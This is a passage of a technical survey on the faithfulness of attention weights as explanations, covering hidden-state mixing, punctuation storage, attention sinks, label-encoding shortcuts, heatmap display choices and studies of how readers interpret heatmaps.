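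They also found signs that training can move information between positions. Accuracy on IMDB fell from 90% to 76% when they kept the trained BiLSTM frozen and searched for very different weights, but stayed at 90% when they trained a new model to use very different weights. Meister and colleagues infer that the new model probably redistributes information among its hidden states. Long reviews repeat their verdict, so the new model might instead rely on different words. But accuracy also held up on SST, at 82%, and its single sentences leave less room for repetition.

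Word-level readings of attention assume that a position keeps its token's identity through all layers, as Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Explain't*. They had hoped to find attention heads that link specific terms to general ones, such as "Labradoodle" to "dog". Instead, they report that by the middle layers the hidden states had become substantially less similar in direction to the tokens' original vectors. They conclude that later states no longer correspond cleanly to individual tokens, but they give no figures for the drop in similarity.

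The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. If a layer rotated all vectors the same way, their similarity to the originals would fall without any mixing. Brunner and colleagues found that direct comparison with the input vectors worked less and less well after the fourth layer, yet their linear map still recovered most tokens. The shares in the table are better evidence of mixing.

Abdelhalim and colleagues also shuffled the token vectors, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions, and found that the attention maps still looked linguistically structured. A map that seems to make sense is therefore weak evidence that its positions still represent their words.

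### When the hidden states point the same way

Mixing can also make the hidden states of a text similar to each other, which limits what the weights can do. Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured this similarity as conicity:

conicity = (cos(h₁, m) + … + cos(hₙ, m)) / n

Here m is the plain average of the hidden states, and cos is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. A conicity close to 1 means all the states lie in a narrow cone around their average. The table compares an LSTM's hidden states with vectors in random directions.

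| Dataset | Conicity, LSTM | Conicity, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| SST | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Diabetes | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Anemia | 0.46 | 0.02 |

The random baseline is higher for short texts because each vector makes up a larger share of the average it is compared with. For n vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, conicity is 1/√n. The LSTM's values are far above the baseline on every dataset.

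A pooled vector is a weighted average with non-negative weights, so it lies inside the cone of hidden states. If the cone is narrow, very different weights produce pooled vectors with nearly the same direction, and often nearly the same output. Mohankumar and colleagues give this as one reason why shuffling the weights often changes the output so little. In their test, shuffling hardly affected the LSTM's output on several datasets, but it had a much larger effect after they trained encoders to produce less similar hidden states. This supports their explanation, although the retraining may have changed more than the similarity of the hidden states.

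High conicity doesn't guarantee that the weights are irrelevant, because it doesn't take the classifier's vector u into account. The hidden states (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a conicity of 0.995, but if u = (0, 5), their evidence is +5 and −5, and the weights alone determine the label. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but if u = (1, 1), both have evidence of 1 and the weights make no difference. Conicity also doesn't measure the vectors' lengths, which affect the evidence too.

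Conicity is higher for the diabetes records than for Yelp reviews, yet the diabetes records are the standard example of a dataset on which the weights matter. Tutek and Šnajder check more directly by passing each hidden state separately through the classifier, which takes account of what the classifier reads.

### Sentence-level information at commas and full stops

In language models, information about a whole phrase or sentence often collects at tokens that mean little by themselves. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested this on the full stop in seven left-to-right models, including versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen. They trained a separate network to reconstruct the preceding text from the full stop's hidden state alone, and counted a reconstruction as correct only if it had every word in the right order.

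For sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the reconstruction was perfect at every layer tested. It was typically more than 85% accurate for lists of three to five nouns and more than 50% accurate for sentences with more complex grammar. The sentences came from templates with a limited vocabulary, which makes the task easier than reconstructing ordinary prose. But the network still had to recover who helped whom, so the full stop's state must contain more than the general topic.

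In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison of token types on Wikipedia text. They trained a copy of each language model to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's hidden states, combined across layers. Determiners and punctuation gave the best reconstructions in all the models they examined, and nouns gave some of the worst.

They also deleted such tokens from test questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9% without punctuation and to 36.5% without stop words. These losses are weaker evidence of storage, because deleting words also makes a text harder to understand and less like the model's training text.

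Successful reconstruction shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) intervened on Pythia, a left-to-right model with 2.8 billion parameters, to test whether it uses the information. They gave it short stories about two people, one who loves parties and one who hates them. Both are invited to a gala, and the model has to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous.

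Tigges and colleagues then replaced some of the model's internal vectors with those from a story in which the preferences were reversed. They kept the self-attention weights fixed, so later positions still drew on the same positions. The table shows how much the gap between the scores for "excited" and "nervous" changed.

| Vectors replaced | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| The phrase about the preference and its comma | −75% |
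| The phrase without the comma | −38% |
| The comma alone | −37% |

The comma mattered about as much as the words it followed. In versions with full stops, the model relied more on the punctuation when the preferences were further from the question. Replacing the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of replacing the phrases when the question came soon after the preferences, and 1.15 times when 22 irrelevant tokens followed each preference.

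Tigges and colleagues found the same pattern in real film reviews. They selected reviews from SST that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, then removed the component of the hidden states that represented sentiment. Removing it at every token reduced accuracy from 100% to 62%, and removing it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%. Commas therefore accounted for nearly half of the loss, although many did not come at the end of a phrase that expressed an opinion.

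This kind of storage varies between models. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three language models to answer questions about short sets of facts and rules. They set hidden states to zero, either at full stops and question marks or everywhere else. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for good performance in five of GPT-2's twelve layers, one of 24 layers in a DeepSeek model, and none of Gemma's layers.

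Even the result for GPT-2 partly reflects the prompt's format. The question mark comes last, after a left-to-right model has processed everything else, and in the later layers it alone was sufficient. The full stops provide better evidence of intermediate storage. When Chauhan and colleagues replaced the state at the first full stop with one from another prompt, the DeepSeek model answered in line with the other prompt about 60% of the time at the fourth layer, compared with about 20% at other layers. The replacement hardly changed Gemma's answers.

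If a pooling layer on top of such a model gives a comma a large weight, the weight may be correct because the comma's hidden state contains the judgment expressed in the preceding clause. The heatmap would still mislead a reader who took it to mean that the comma itself influenced the decision. This may be one reason heatmaps often highlight function words and punctuation.

### Do the weights at least rank the hidden states?

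Defenders of the weights can reply that mixing is a problem only for heatmaps drawn over words, because the weights may still faithfully rank the hidden states that the pooling layer combines. In the most direct comparison, Meister and colleagues computed Kendall's tau between the weights and two measures of importance, gradients and leave-one-out, once for the input words and once for the hidden states.

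| Encoder and dataset | Gradients, words | Gradients, hidden states | Leave-one-out, words | Leave-one-out, hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.70 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.49 |
| Transformer, IMDB | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.16 |

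The results for the BiLSTM support the reply. On every dataset and by both measures, the weights agree much better with the importance of hidden states than with the importance of words. The agreement that Jain and Wallace found may therefore be weak in large part because of the encoder rather than the pooling layer.

However, part of the stronger agreement follows from the arithmetic. A hidden state's weight is a factor in both its gradient and the effect of erasing it, so some correlation is to be expected even if the weights are unrelated to the evidence.

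The transformer is a partial exception. Its weights agree well with the gradients of hidden states but hardly at all with leave-one-out. This may be because the heavily weighted states are redundant, like the five sentences about sport. Removing a state with a small weight but unusual evidence can then have a larger effect.

Serrano and Smith had deliberately tested the same limited claim, which they called "the lowest standard of interpretability that attention might be expected to meet". Their erasures showed that the weights often fail this standard in individual texts. The reply is therefore right about where to look for faithfulness, but the weights rank the hidden states only approximately.

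A perfect ranking of hidden states could show a developer that a pooling layer takes most of its information from the end of a text, or from full stops. But most readers of a heatmap want to know which words mattered, and to learn that, the developer would still have to trace each heavily weighted state back through the encoder. This was easy in the three-word example because the mixing proportions were known. In a trained encoder, it takes gradients or a similar method, which could also measure each word's effect on the output directly, without the weights.

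Treating a position's weight as a measure of the word there is safer when the encoder can mix only a little information between positions. In Serrano and Smith's convolutional models, for example, a large weight can reflect at most five words, and a heatmap could shade all five.

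## When do the weights fall on function words or spurious patterns?

Mantri and colleagues plotted the weights that two pooling layers gave to the same sentences, using hidden states from a frozen BERT encoder. AdaPool scores each hidden state separately. GLOT, which they designed, lets tokens exchange information before it scores them. For the question "What is the maximum number of genetically unique individuals that human genome allows?", AdaPool put a large weight on "What", while GLOT's largest weights fell on "genome" and "individuals". For "A person is riding a horse", AdaPool gave more weight to "a", and GLOT gave more to "riding" and "horse".

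Mantri and colleagues suggest that AdaPool overfits to common patterns, meaning that it has learned regularities in its training data that do not hold elsewhere. This could explain a large weight on a function word, but there are other possible explanations, and they have different consequences for reading the heatmap.

### What AdaPool and GLOT compute

Brothers, who proposed this form of AdaPool, divides the input vectors into signal, on which the correct answer depends, and noise. With k signal vectors, the ideal weights are 1/k for each of them and 0 for the rest. AdaPool approximates these weights with a softmax over the dot products between a query and each vector. Instead of learning one query for all inputs, Brothers takes the query from the input, preferably from a vector known to carry signal. On a standard set of small images with 100 classes, accuracy was 61.2% with a query from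 the central patches and 57.1% with one from a corner.

A softmax never produces a weight of exactly zero, so some weight always falls on noise. Brothers derives bounds on the error, which shrinks as the gap between signal and noise scores grows. In the simplest case, all signal tokens have the same score, which exceeds the score of every noise token by M. The noise tokens in a text of n tokens then have a combined weight of

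(n − k) / (k exp(M) + n − k)

With three signal tokens and a gap of 2, the noise tokens share 43% of the weight in a text of 20 tokens and 90% in a text of 200. Each signal token still has about seven times the weight of a noise token. Function words can therefore hold most of the total weight because there are so many of them, but their number does not explain why one of them would be the darkest word in a heatmap.

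Brothers tested AdaPool on synthetic data, simulated control tasks and images, but not on text. Mantri and colleagues used a different version, which scores each hidden state with a small two-layer network containing a tanh, much like the formula of Yang and colleagues, and takes no query from the input. The heatmaps from Mantri and colleagues therefore tell us more about ordinary attention pooling than about Brothers's design.

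GLOT works in three steps:

1. It computes the cosine between every two hidden states in a text and links the tokens whose cosine exceeds a threshold, 0.6 in the main configuration.
2. A graph neural network updates the tokens in two rounds. In each round, every token collects the vectors of its linked neighbours and combines them with its own.
3. The tanh formula scores the updated vectors, and a softmax turns the scores into weights for averaging them.

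GLOT's second step mixes the token states again after BERT has already mixed them, and the weights apply to the result. Without this step, GLOT reduces to ordinary attention pooling. GLOT also keeps each token's earlier vectors alongside the updated ones, but the updated vector for "genome" can contain information from any token up to two links away. A dark shade on "genome" is therefore weaker evidence about that word than the same shade in an AdaPool heatmap would be.

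### Has AdaPool overfitted?

Two sentences can illustrate a tendency but are too few to show how common it is. Mantri and colleagues describe the plotted weights as token contributions, but they do not multiply the weights by the evidence at each position, and they report no erasure test for these sentences. The weight on "What" might therefore have had little effect on the output.

Their accuracy results cover many more texts, but some of those results come from a different encoder than the heatmaps do. The table gives scores out of 100. The rows for MTEB, a large benchmark of text embeddings, show averages over each type of task.

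| Test | Encoder | Mean pooling | AdaPool | GLOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quora question pairs (F1) | BERT | 29.0 | 40.2 | 62.2 |
| Quora question pairs (F1) | Mistral-7B | 57.4 | 49.1 | 64.1 |
| MTEB classification | Mistral-7B | 51.8 | 49.1 | 47.3 |
| MTEB clustering | Mistral-7B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 30.0 |
| MTEB sentence similarity | Mistral-7B | 45.7 | 43.3 | 46.0 |

Mantri and colleagues do not name the encoder for the MTEB averages, but the individual scores match those they report elsewhere for Mistral-7B, a left-to-right language model. With BERT, the encoder in the heatmaps, GLOT beat AdaPool on all seven MTEB tasks they report. This advantage does not extend to every encoder and task.

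GLOT's better score does not show that AdaPool overfitted. Overfitting would appear as a gap between results on training data and on new data, which Mantri and colleagues do not report. With BERT, AdaPool beat mean pooling on question pairs by 11 points, so its learned weights were of some use. With Mistral-7B, it scored 8 points below mean pooling, which fits overfitting better, but the heatmaps do not come from that model. GLOT also has more capacity to overfit, with 8.9 million trainable parameters on Mistral-7B compared with AdaPool's 2.1 million.

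The classifier for question pairs suggests another explanation. Mantri and colleagues pool each question separately, join the two pooled vectors z₁ and z₂ end to end, and apply a linear classifier. Its score for "duplicate" over "not duplicate" has the form

S = u₁ · z₁ + u₂ · z₂ + c

This adds a number for one question to a number for the other. No term compares the two questions, so the classifier cannot check whether both are about genomes. It can only learn which questions are more likely to occur in duplicate pairs. The low scores are consistent with this limitation. About 37% of the pairs in the dataset are duplicates, so a classifier that labelled every pair a duplicate would have an F1 of about 54, well above AdaPool's 40 with BERT.

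For such a classifier, the type of question might be as informative as its topic. The word "what" could then help it classify new pairs from the same dataset, even though the word has nothing to do with whether two questions mean the same thing. "What" would then be a spurious cue, but relying on it would not be overfitting in the usual sense.

Another experiment gives better evidence that exchanging information helps. Mantri and colleagues hid a short phrase, such as one stating that a file has one thing but not another, among random words, and the label depended on the logic of the phrase. With BERT, AdaPool's accuracy fell from 91.4% to 61.6% as the share of random words rose from 20% to 90%, while GLOT's stayed above 97%. Large weights on function words are not a fault in themselves, though, because the important words in this test include "not", and a pooling layer that ignored function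 words would do badly.

### Function words that carry content from the sentence

The hidden state at a function word or punctuation mark can contain information about the surrounding sentence, as in the experiments on commas and full stops. To trace when this happens, Chauhan and colleagues replaced the hidden states of a prompt's whole first sentence with those from another prompt. The replacement strongly affected the answer in early layers, but its effect then dropped sharply. In GPT-2 and the DeepSeek model, the drop came at the layer where replacing only the first full stop's hidden state had its largest effect. Chauhan and colleagues infer that the sentence's information had moved to the full stop by then.

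Razzhigaev and colleagues found that deleting stop words and punctuation also hurt performance on a test with long texts, even when they deleted only tokens that were irrelevant to the question. This fits the idea that these tokens help a model keep track of context, though deletion also makes the text less natural.

BERT's attention is bidirectional, so the hidden states of "What" and "a" can store information from the whole sentence. Brunner and colleagues found that determiners and pronouns in BERT influence their own hidden states less than nouns and verbs influence theirs, so their states can hold more information from other tokens. AdaPool may therefore have weighted "What" heavily because its hidden state was useful. However, most of the direct evidence for this kind of storage comes from punctuation in left-to-right models.

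Tehenan, Natarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Decomposition of Sentence Representations*, provide evidence against a large role for punctuation. They studied MiniLM, a small encoder trained to produce sentence embeddings by mean pooling. They first wrote each token's vector as a sum of a few "atoms" from a learned dictionary of 64 vectors. The pooled vector s is then a sum of the same atoms, and atom k contributes

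aₖ = z̄ₖ (dₖ · s)

Here dₖ is the atom and z̄ₖ is its average strength over the tokens of the sentence. If the atoms reproduce the vectors exactly, these contributions add up to the squared length of s. Tehenan and colleagues then divided each atom's contribution among parts of speech according to how often tokens of each kind activate it. Nouns, verbs and proper nouns had the largest shares, and punctuation had a far smaller one.

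Mean pooling gives every token the same weight, so the differences between parts of speech must come from the vectors and from how common each part of speech is. The result makes it unlikely that sentence embeddings generally get most of their content from punctuation. It is weaker evidence about what individual positions store, because if a comma strongly activates an atom that is mostly active at nouns, the method attributes most of that contribution to nouns. Tehenan and colleagues also trained the dictionary to predict parts of speech and to reconstruct each word's vector before any mixing, which favours atoms tied to types of words. They analysed pooling in only one model and did not test learned weights.

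### Attention sinks

A token can also receive a large weight when no token is particularly relevant, because softmax weights must sum to one. In self-attention, the excess weight often goes to an attention sink.

In an early example, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019, *What Does BERT Look At?*) ran BERT on 1,000 Wikipedia passages and found that more than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator token. This token occurs twice in each passage, and most passages have 128 tokens, so equal weights would have given it about 1/64 of the total. In the last layers, many heads favoured full stops and commas instead. Clark and colleagues suggest that BERT treats these tokens differently because the special tokens are always present and full stops and commas are the most common tokens after "the".

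Clark and colleagues proposed that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", an operation that changes nothing. This would explain why changing the attention to the separator hardly affected BERT's output. Two observations made them doubt the alternative, that the separator collects information about the passage for other heads to use. First, when heads computed a new vector for the separator, they placed more than 90% of their attention on separators, so they gathered little from the passage. Second, heads with a recognizable function attended to the separator when that function did not apply. In one head, for example, direct objects attended to their verbs, while words other than nouns mostly attended to the separator.

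In current language models, the sink is usually the first token. In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) counted a head as having a sink if it gave the first token an average weight above 0.3. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, 99% of heads met this criterion on ordinary text and 91% did on random tokens, so the sink hardly depends on meaning. The sink disappeared when the input was one token repeated, because all positions then had the same hidden state.

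Gu and colleagues also trained small language models to find what causes sinks. The sinks appeared after 1,000 to 2,000 training steps and could move to other positions when the training data or objective changed. When the researchers replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, which computes each weight separately without making them sum to one, no sinks emerged in models of up to a billion parameters. The requirement that weights sum to one is therefore at least part of the cause, and attention pooling has the same requirement.

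Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they limit mixing. In a deep network, repeated averaging could make the hidden states too similar to tell apart. A head that gives most of its weight to a sink with a short vector adds little to the other positions. To test this, they changed one word in a text, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how much the effect spread through Gemma 7B. It spread much more when they removed the start marker, which normally serves as the sink. In the largest Llama 3.1 model, almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt went to the start marker.

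In one Gemma head, a sink works as a default. The head attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the start marker. The vector it takes from the apostrophe is the longest in the example and the one from the start marker is the shortest, so the head changes a position's hidden state substantially after an apostrophe and hardly at all elsewhere.

This explanation does not directly apply to pooling. A self-attention layer adds the head's output to the position's previous vector, so a small output leaves that vector almost unchanged. In ordinary attention pooling, the classifier receives only the pooled vector, so weight on an irrelevant token dilutes the evidence from the other tokens, as "a" did in "a dull film". Brothers's AdaPool is an exception because it adds the pooled vector back to the query, which makes a no-op possible.

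Such a default can still be useful in ordinary pooling. If a detector has a constant term of c = −2, putting the weight on a neutral token keeps the detector's score near −2 and the probability of a detection near 0.12. A high weight on "a" would then mean that the scoring function had found nothing relevant.

A sink from the encoder may still contribute substantially to a pooled average. The sink's short vectors in self-attention are transformed versions of its hidden states, but pooling uses the hidden states themselves. Gu and colleagues found that from an early layer on, the first token's hidden state is much longer than those of other tokens. A pooling layer that uses states from these layers could therefore be sensitive to even a small weight on the first token.

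### Weights that encode the label

Bai, Liang and colleagues point out in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* (2020) that the choice of which tokens to highlight can itself carry information to the classifier. They call this a combinatorial shortcut. For example, a network could highlight the first word of every positive text and the last word of every negative one, whatever those words are. The classifier would then only need to detect which position had the weight.

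Bai and colleagues trained a network on IMDB film reviews, adding the same four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The part of the network that computed the weights could use the whole review but could assign weight only to the review's first five tokens and the four letters. The network then either summed the weighted vectors or passed them through an RCNN, a further network that takes account of word order. They kept the word vectors fixed so that training could not store the label in the letters' vectors.

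The letters occur in every review, so their presence doesn't help distinguish positive reviews from negative ones. If the weights marked informative words, the letters should have received very little weight. The table shows the letters' average weights on the training data over ten runs.

| Next step | Reviews | A | B | C | D | All four letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Positive | 68.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 68.3% |
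| Sum | Negative | 0.1% | 36.6% | 38.3% | 18.5% | 93.5% |
| RCNN | Positive | 16.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 17.0% |
| RCNN | Negative | 1.3% | 20.2% | 50.4% | 13.3% | 85.2% |

If all nine tokens had equal weights, the letters would have received 44% of the total. With summing, they received far more in both classes, and the label affected which letters received the weight. The summed vector was therefore close to the vector for "A" in a positive review and to a mixture of the other three letters' vectors in a negative one. With the RCNN, the letters received less than 44% in positive reviews, but the difference between the classes was still very large.

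The same letters tended to play the same roles in every run. Bai and colleagues think this is because the fixed vector for "A" is slightly closer to "good" than to "bad", while the vectors for the other letters are closer to "bad". Training seems to have amplified this meaningless difference until the letters encoded the label.

Making such codes less useful moved the weights back to the words. In one method, Bai and colleagues first trained the later part of the network with random weights, then froze it and trained only the part that computes the weights. This reduced the letters' share in the summing network to 6.9% in positive reviews and 20.6% in negative ones. In the other method, they multiplied each training example's loss by

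P(y) / P(y | m)

where y is the label and m stands for the weights. An example counts for less if its weights already reveal its label. The letters' shares fell to 6.5% and 6.7% with summing. With the RCNN, their share in positive reviews rose from 17.0% to 20.5%, while that in negative reviews fell from 85.2% to 20.8%. The letters still received weight, but their total share no longer distinguished the classes.

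Bai and colleagues found a similar effect in L2X, a method that explains another model's prediction by selecting a few words, here ten per IMDB review. The original model made the same prediction from those words alone as from the full review 89.2% of the time. When the selecting network also received the original model's prediction, agreement fell to 48.8%, about the same as guessing between two classes, and the selected words now included frequent but uninformative ones such as "and". The selection probably encoded the prediction in a way that worked for the network trained alongside it but not for the original model. The two remedies raised agreement to 97.1% and 94.3%.

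The experiment with the letters unusually favored encoding the reviewer's verdict in the weights. The weights could depend on the whole review, but the summed vectors came from only five of its words, so the verdict could reach the classifier mainly through the weights. In ordinary attention pooling, the same hidden state determines both a token's score and what enters the average. If the state at "a" contains enough about the verdict to receive a high score, the classifier can usually get the verdict directly from that state, which makes encoding it in the weights less useful.

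A start marker in a left-to-right model may be an exception. No other token can influence its hidden state, so that state is the same in every text. Its contribution a₁e₁ still varies with its weight a₁, which depends on the scores of the other tokens. If the marker has strong evidence for one class, its weight could work like the weight of "A" in the experiment.

### Telling the cases apart

A high weight on a function word can mean that the model uses a spurious cue, that the word's position stores useful content from other words, or that the weight has little effect on the model's output. The heatmap can look the same in all three cases, but experiments on the network can distinguish them.

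Suppose a network gives the tokens of "a dull film" weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and a score of −1.6:

- **Spurious cue:** The evidence is −2, 0 and 0. The word "a" itself provides the −2 because it happened to be more common in negative training reviews.
- **Stored content:** The evidence is also −2, 0 and 0, but the −2 comes from "dull", which the encoder has mixed into the state at "a".
- **Little effect:** The encoder has spread the evidence from "dull" evenly, so it is −1.6 at every position.

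The table shows the score after three interventions, assuming that "this" is a neutral word and that replacing "a" with "this" doesn't change the weights.

| Intervention | Spurious cue | Stored content | Little effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set the weight on "a" to zero and rescale the others | 0 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Replace the word "a" with "this" and rerun the network | 0 | −1.6 | −1.6 |
| Keep the weights, but take the state at "a" from "a superb film" | −1.6 | +1.6 | +0.96 |

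Erasing a token's weight, as Serrano and Smith did, shows when that weight has little effect. Erasure cannot show whether the word itself is a cue or its state stores content from other words, because the score falls to 0 in both cases. Replacing the word distinguishes the two, and transplanting the state confirms the result. Tigges and colleagues used a similar transplant at commas.

The transplant also changes the score in the last column, because the state at "a" contains the verdict even though the token's weight makes no difference. Erasing the weight of a neutral token that dilutes the evidence, by contrast, makes the prediction stronger.

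Detecting a combinatorial shortcut requires one more test. Suppose the evidence is always −2 at "a", 0 at the middle word and +2 at "film", and the weights shift from "a" to "film" when the review is positive. Replacing the word "a" would change the score but transplanting its state would not, as with a spurious cue. An experimenter can instead keep all the states from "a dull film" and impose the weights from "a superb film". If those weights are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score changes from −1.4 to +1.4. With the spurious cue, the weight would stay on "a" and the score would not change.

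For their second remedy, Bai and colleagues trained a classifier to predict the label from the weights alone. If such a classifier succeeds, there may be a shortcut, but success doesn't prove it, because weights that follow informative words also differ between classes.

In real networks, the results will be less clear and will vary between texts, so the tests need many examples. For AdaPool, one could replace "What" with "Which" in questions where this hardly changes the meaning. If the predictions changed consistently, the classifier would be relying on the question word. If they stayed the same, but did change when the hidden state at "What" was replaced with the one from an unrelated question, the position would be storing content from other words.

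The words that GLOT highlights need the same tests. A person would choose "Genome" over "What" as a reason, which makes it more plausible but doesn't show that the model relied on it. Content words can also be spurious cues, as when a probe gives its weight to words that reveal a person's gender.

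## What do people conclude from a heatmap of weights?

Readers of a published heatmap can rarely erase weights or transplant hidden states. They see only the picture, and its appearance depends on choices a designer makes after the network has run.

### From weights to shades

Heatmap software converts each weight into a shade. The simplest rule shows a weight of 0 as white and a weight of 1 as the full colour. This works only for short texts, because pooling weights sum to one. In a 200-token review, the average weight is 0.005, so even a token with ten times that weight would look almost white.

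One remedy is min-max rescaling within each text:

shade = (weight − smallest weight) / (largest weight − smallest weight)

The palest token then always has a shade of 0 and the darkest a shade of 1. The table compares this rule with dividing each weight by the largest one, using the weights that two imaginary networks give to the same sentence.

| Token | Weight, network A | Weight, network B | Min-max shade, A and B | Weight ÷ largest, A | Weight ÷ largest, B |
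|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| film | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| was | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| rather | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| slow | 0.22 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two heatmaps are identical after min-max rescaling, and "slow" is the only dark word in both. But network B gives "slow" 28 times the weight of "The", while network A gives it only 1.16 times as much and is close to plain averaging. If the evidence at every position lies between −3 and 3, replacing the weights with equal ones changes A's score by at most 0.12 and B's by at most 2.16. The heatmaps would show this difference if each weight were divided by the largest weight, or multiplied by the number of tokens, which gives "slow" 1.1 times an equal share in A and 2.8 times in B.

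Rescaling the weights within each text also means that the same shade can stand for different weights in different texts. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) avoided this by dividing every score in its data by 0.405, the largest score observed. The scores came from SHAP rather than attention, but the same method works for weights.

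Other choices can change which word is darkest:

- **Word pieces:** If "dreadful" consists of three tokens with weights of 0.10 each and "film" has 0.15, adding the pieces makes "dreadful" the darker word and averaging them makes it the paler one.
- **Special tokens:** If a separator holds 0.90 of the weight and the designer drops it and rescales the rest, a word with a weight of 0.04 appears to have 0.40.
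- **Several heads:** If one head gives a word 0.90 and three others give it 0.02, the average is 0.24 and the maximum is 0.90.

Self-attention weights form a matrix, so showing them as one colour per token requires a further choice. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool from the AI company Anthropic for browsing the weights of single attention heads. By default, the tool colours each token by the largest weight its position gives to any position, and pressing a key switches to the largest weight it receives. A dark word can therefore mark a position that collects information or one that supplies it.

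### How readers perceive the shades

Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, tested whether people accurately read the importance that a heatmap displays. They showed 50 people 150 sentences from reviews, with each word shaded in red, and asked how important one of the words had been to a sentiment model, from 1 to 7. The shades were random, so if a word's other properties consistently affected the ratings, that effect had to come from the readers.

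The shade had by far the strongest effect on the ratings, so people read the heatmaps roughly as intended. But ratings also rose with a word's length up to about eight letters, perhaps because longer words have a larger coloured area. Ratings were lower in longer sentences and depended on how a word's shade ranked among the others. Words with strong sentiment also received higher ratings, which suggests that readers partly reported what they would have found important themselves.

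One participant commented that they gave a red full stop only a 3 because its importance made no sense to them. Discounting a token this way is a particular problem for pooling weights, because the hidden state at a full stop can contain the content of a whole sentence. Participants also treated very pale shades as no colour, although the scores of those words differ only slightly from those of somewhat darker words.

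The effect of word length appeared again in a German study and in a study that used real attribution scores. Several other effects appeared in only some of the studies.

Neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. In the study by Jacovi and colleagues, 64 people rated the importance of words in randomly shaded Wikipedia sentences. When a moderately shaded word formed a phrase with the word to its left, as in "New York", its perceived importance moved towards the left word's shade. When neighbouring words were unrelated, the effect reversed, so a word seemed less important next to a darker one. Neighbours also influenced ratings when the shading showed SHAP values from a real model, but left and right neighbours had different effects. A reader may therefore misjudge the weight of "York" even if the heatmap displays it correctly.

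Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bars of equal width, which removed the effect of word length but left most of the other distortions. However, readers may not like bars. In *User Perception of Attention Visualizations*, Carvallo, Parra and colleagues (2025) asked five medical experts to each sort 200 research abstracts by type of study. The experts saw self-attention weights from a transformer's last layer, averaged over heads, in several formats.

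Five people rated the helpfulness of the highlighted words on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were only 1.6 to 1.8 when bars under the words showed the weights, and 2.0 to 2.6 in the comparisons where shading did significantly better. The model's predicted probability was rated above 4 throughout. The sample is small, and the ratings measure preference rather than how accurately people read the weights. The ratings may also be low because the weights were uninformative, which no display format could fix.

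### Weights that look sensible

Readers who perceive every shade of a heatmap correctly still have to decide whether to believe it, and they tend to judge its plausibility, or how convincing the explanation looks. Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) compared this judgment with a test of faithfulness in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*. Their model applied attention pooling to a BiLSTM's hidden states to determine how one party in a sentence feels about another. They trained an ordinary version and a guided version, which also learned to put its weight on words that people had marked as expressing the sentiment.

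Crowdworkers then compared the two heatmaps for news sentences that both versions had classified correctly. In about 700 judgements, they called the guided weights sensible 93.3% of the time and the ordinary weights 87.9%. They judged the guided weights better in 34.7% of cases and the ordinary weights better in 18.0%, and called the rest draws.

To test faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues used leave-one-out, replacing each word in turn with a placeholder to find the most influential one. In the guided model, a search from the heaviest word down would reach that word after 17 words on average. The words ranked above it held 68.8% of the weight, more than the 50% they expected from a random ranking. They concluded that the weights were plausible but not faithful.

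The comparison with chance is doubtful, because 50% is the right baseline only when the weights are nearly equal. If five words in a sentence of 30 share all the weight almost equally, the words ranked above a randomly chosen word hold about 90% of it on average. The guided model learned to spread its weight over marked phrases, which were typically longer than four words, so its baseline was probably well above 50%. Its weights may therefore have done better than chance. An average rank of 17 is still poor for anyone who looks only at the few darkest words.

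On a second dataset, where the marked phrases were mostly one or two words long, guidance reduced the average rank from more than 8 to between 2 and 3. Plausible weights can therefore also be faithful, but no one could have used the crowdworkers' approval to identify the dataset where they were.

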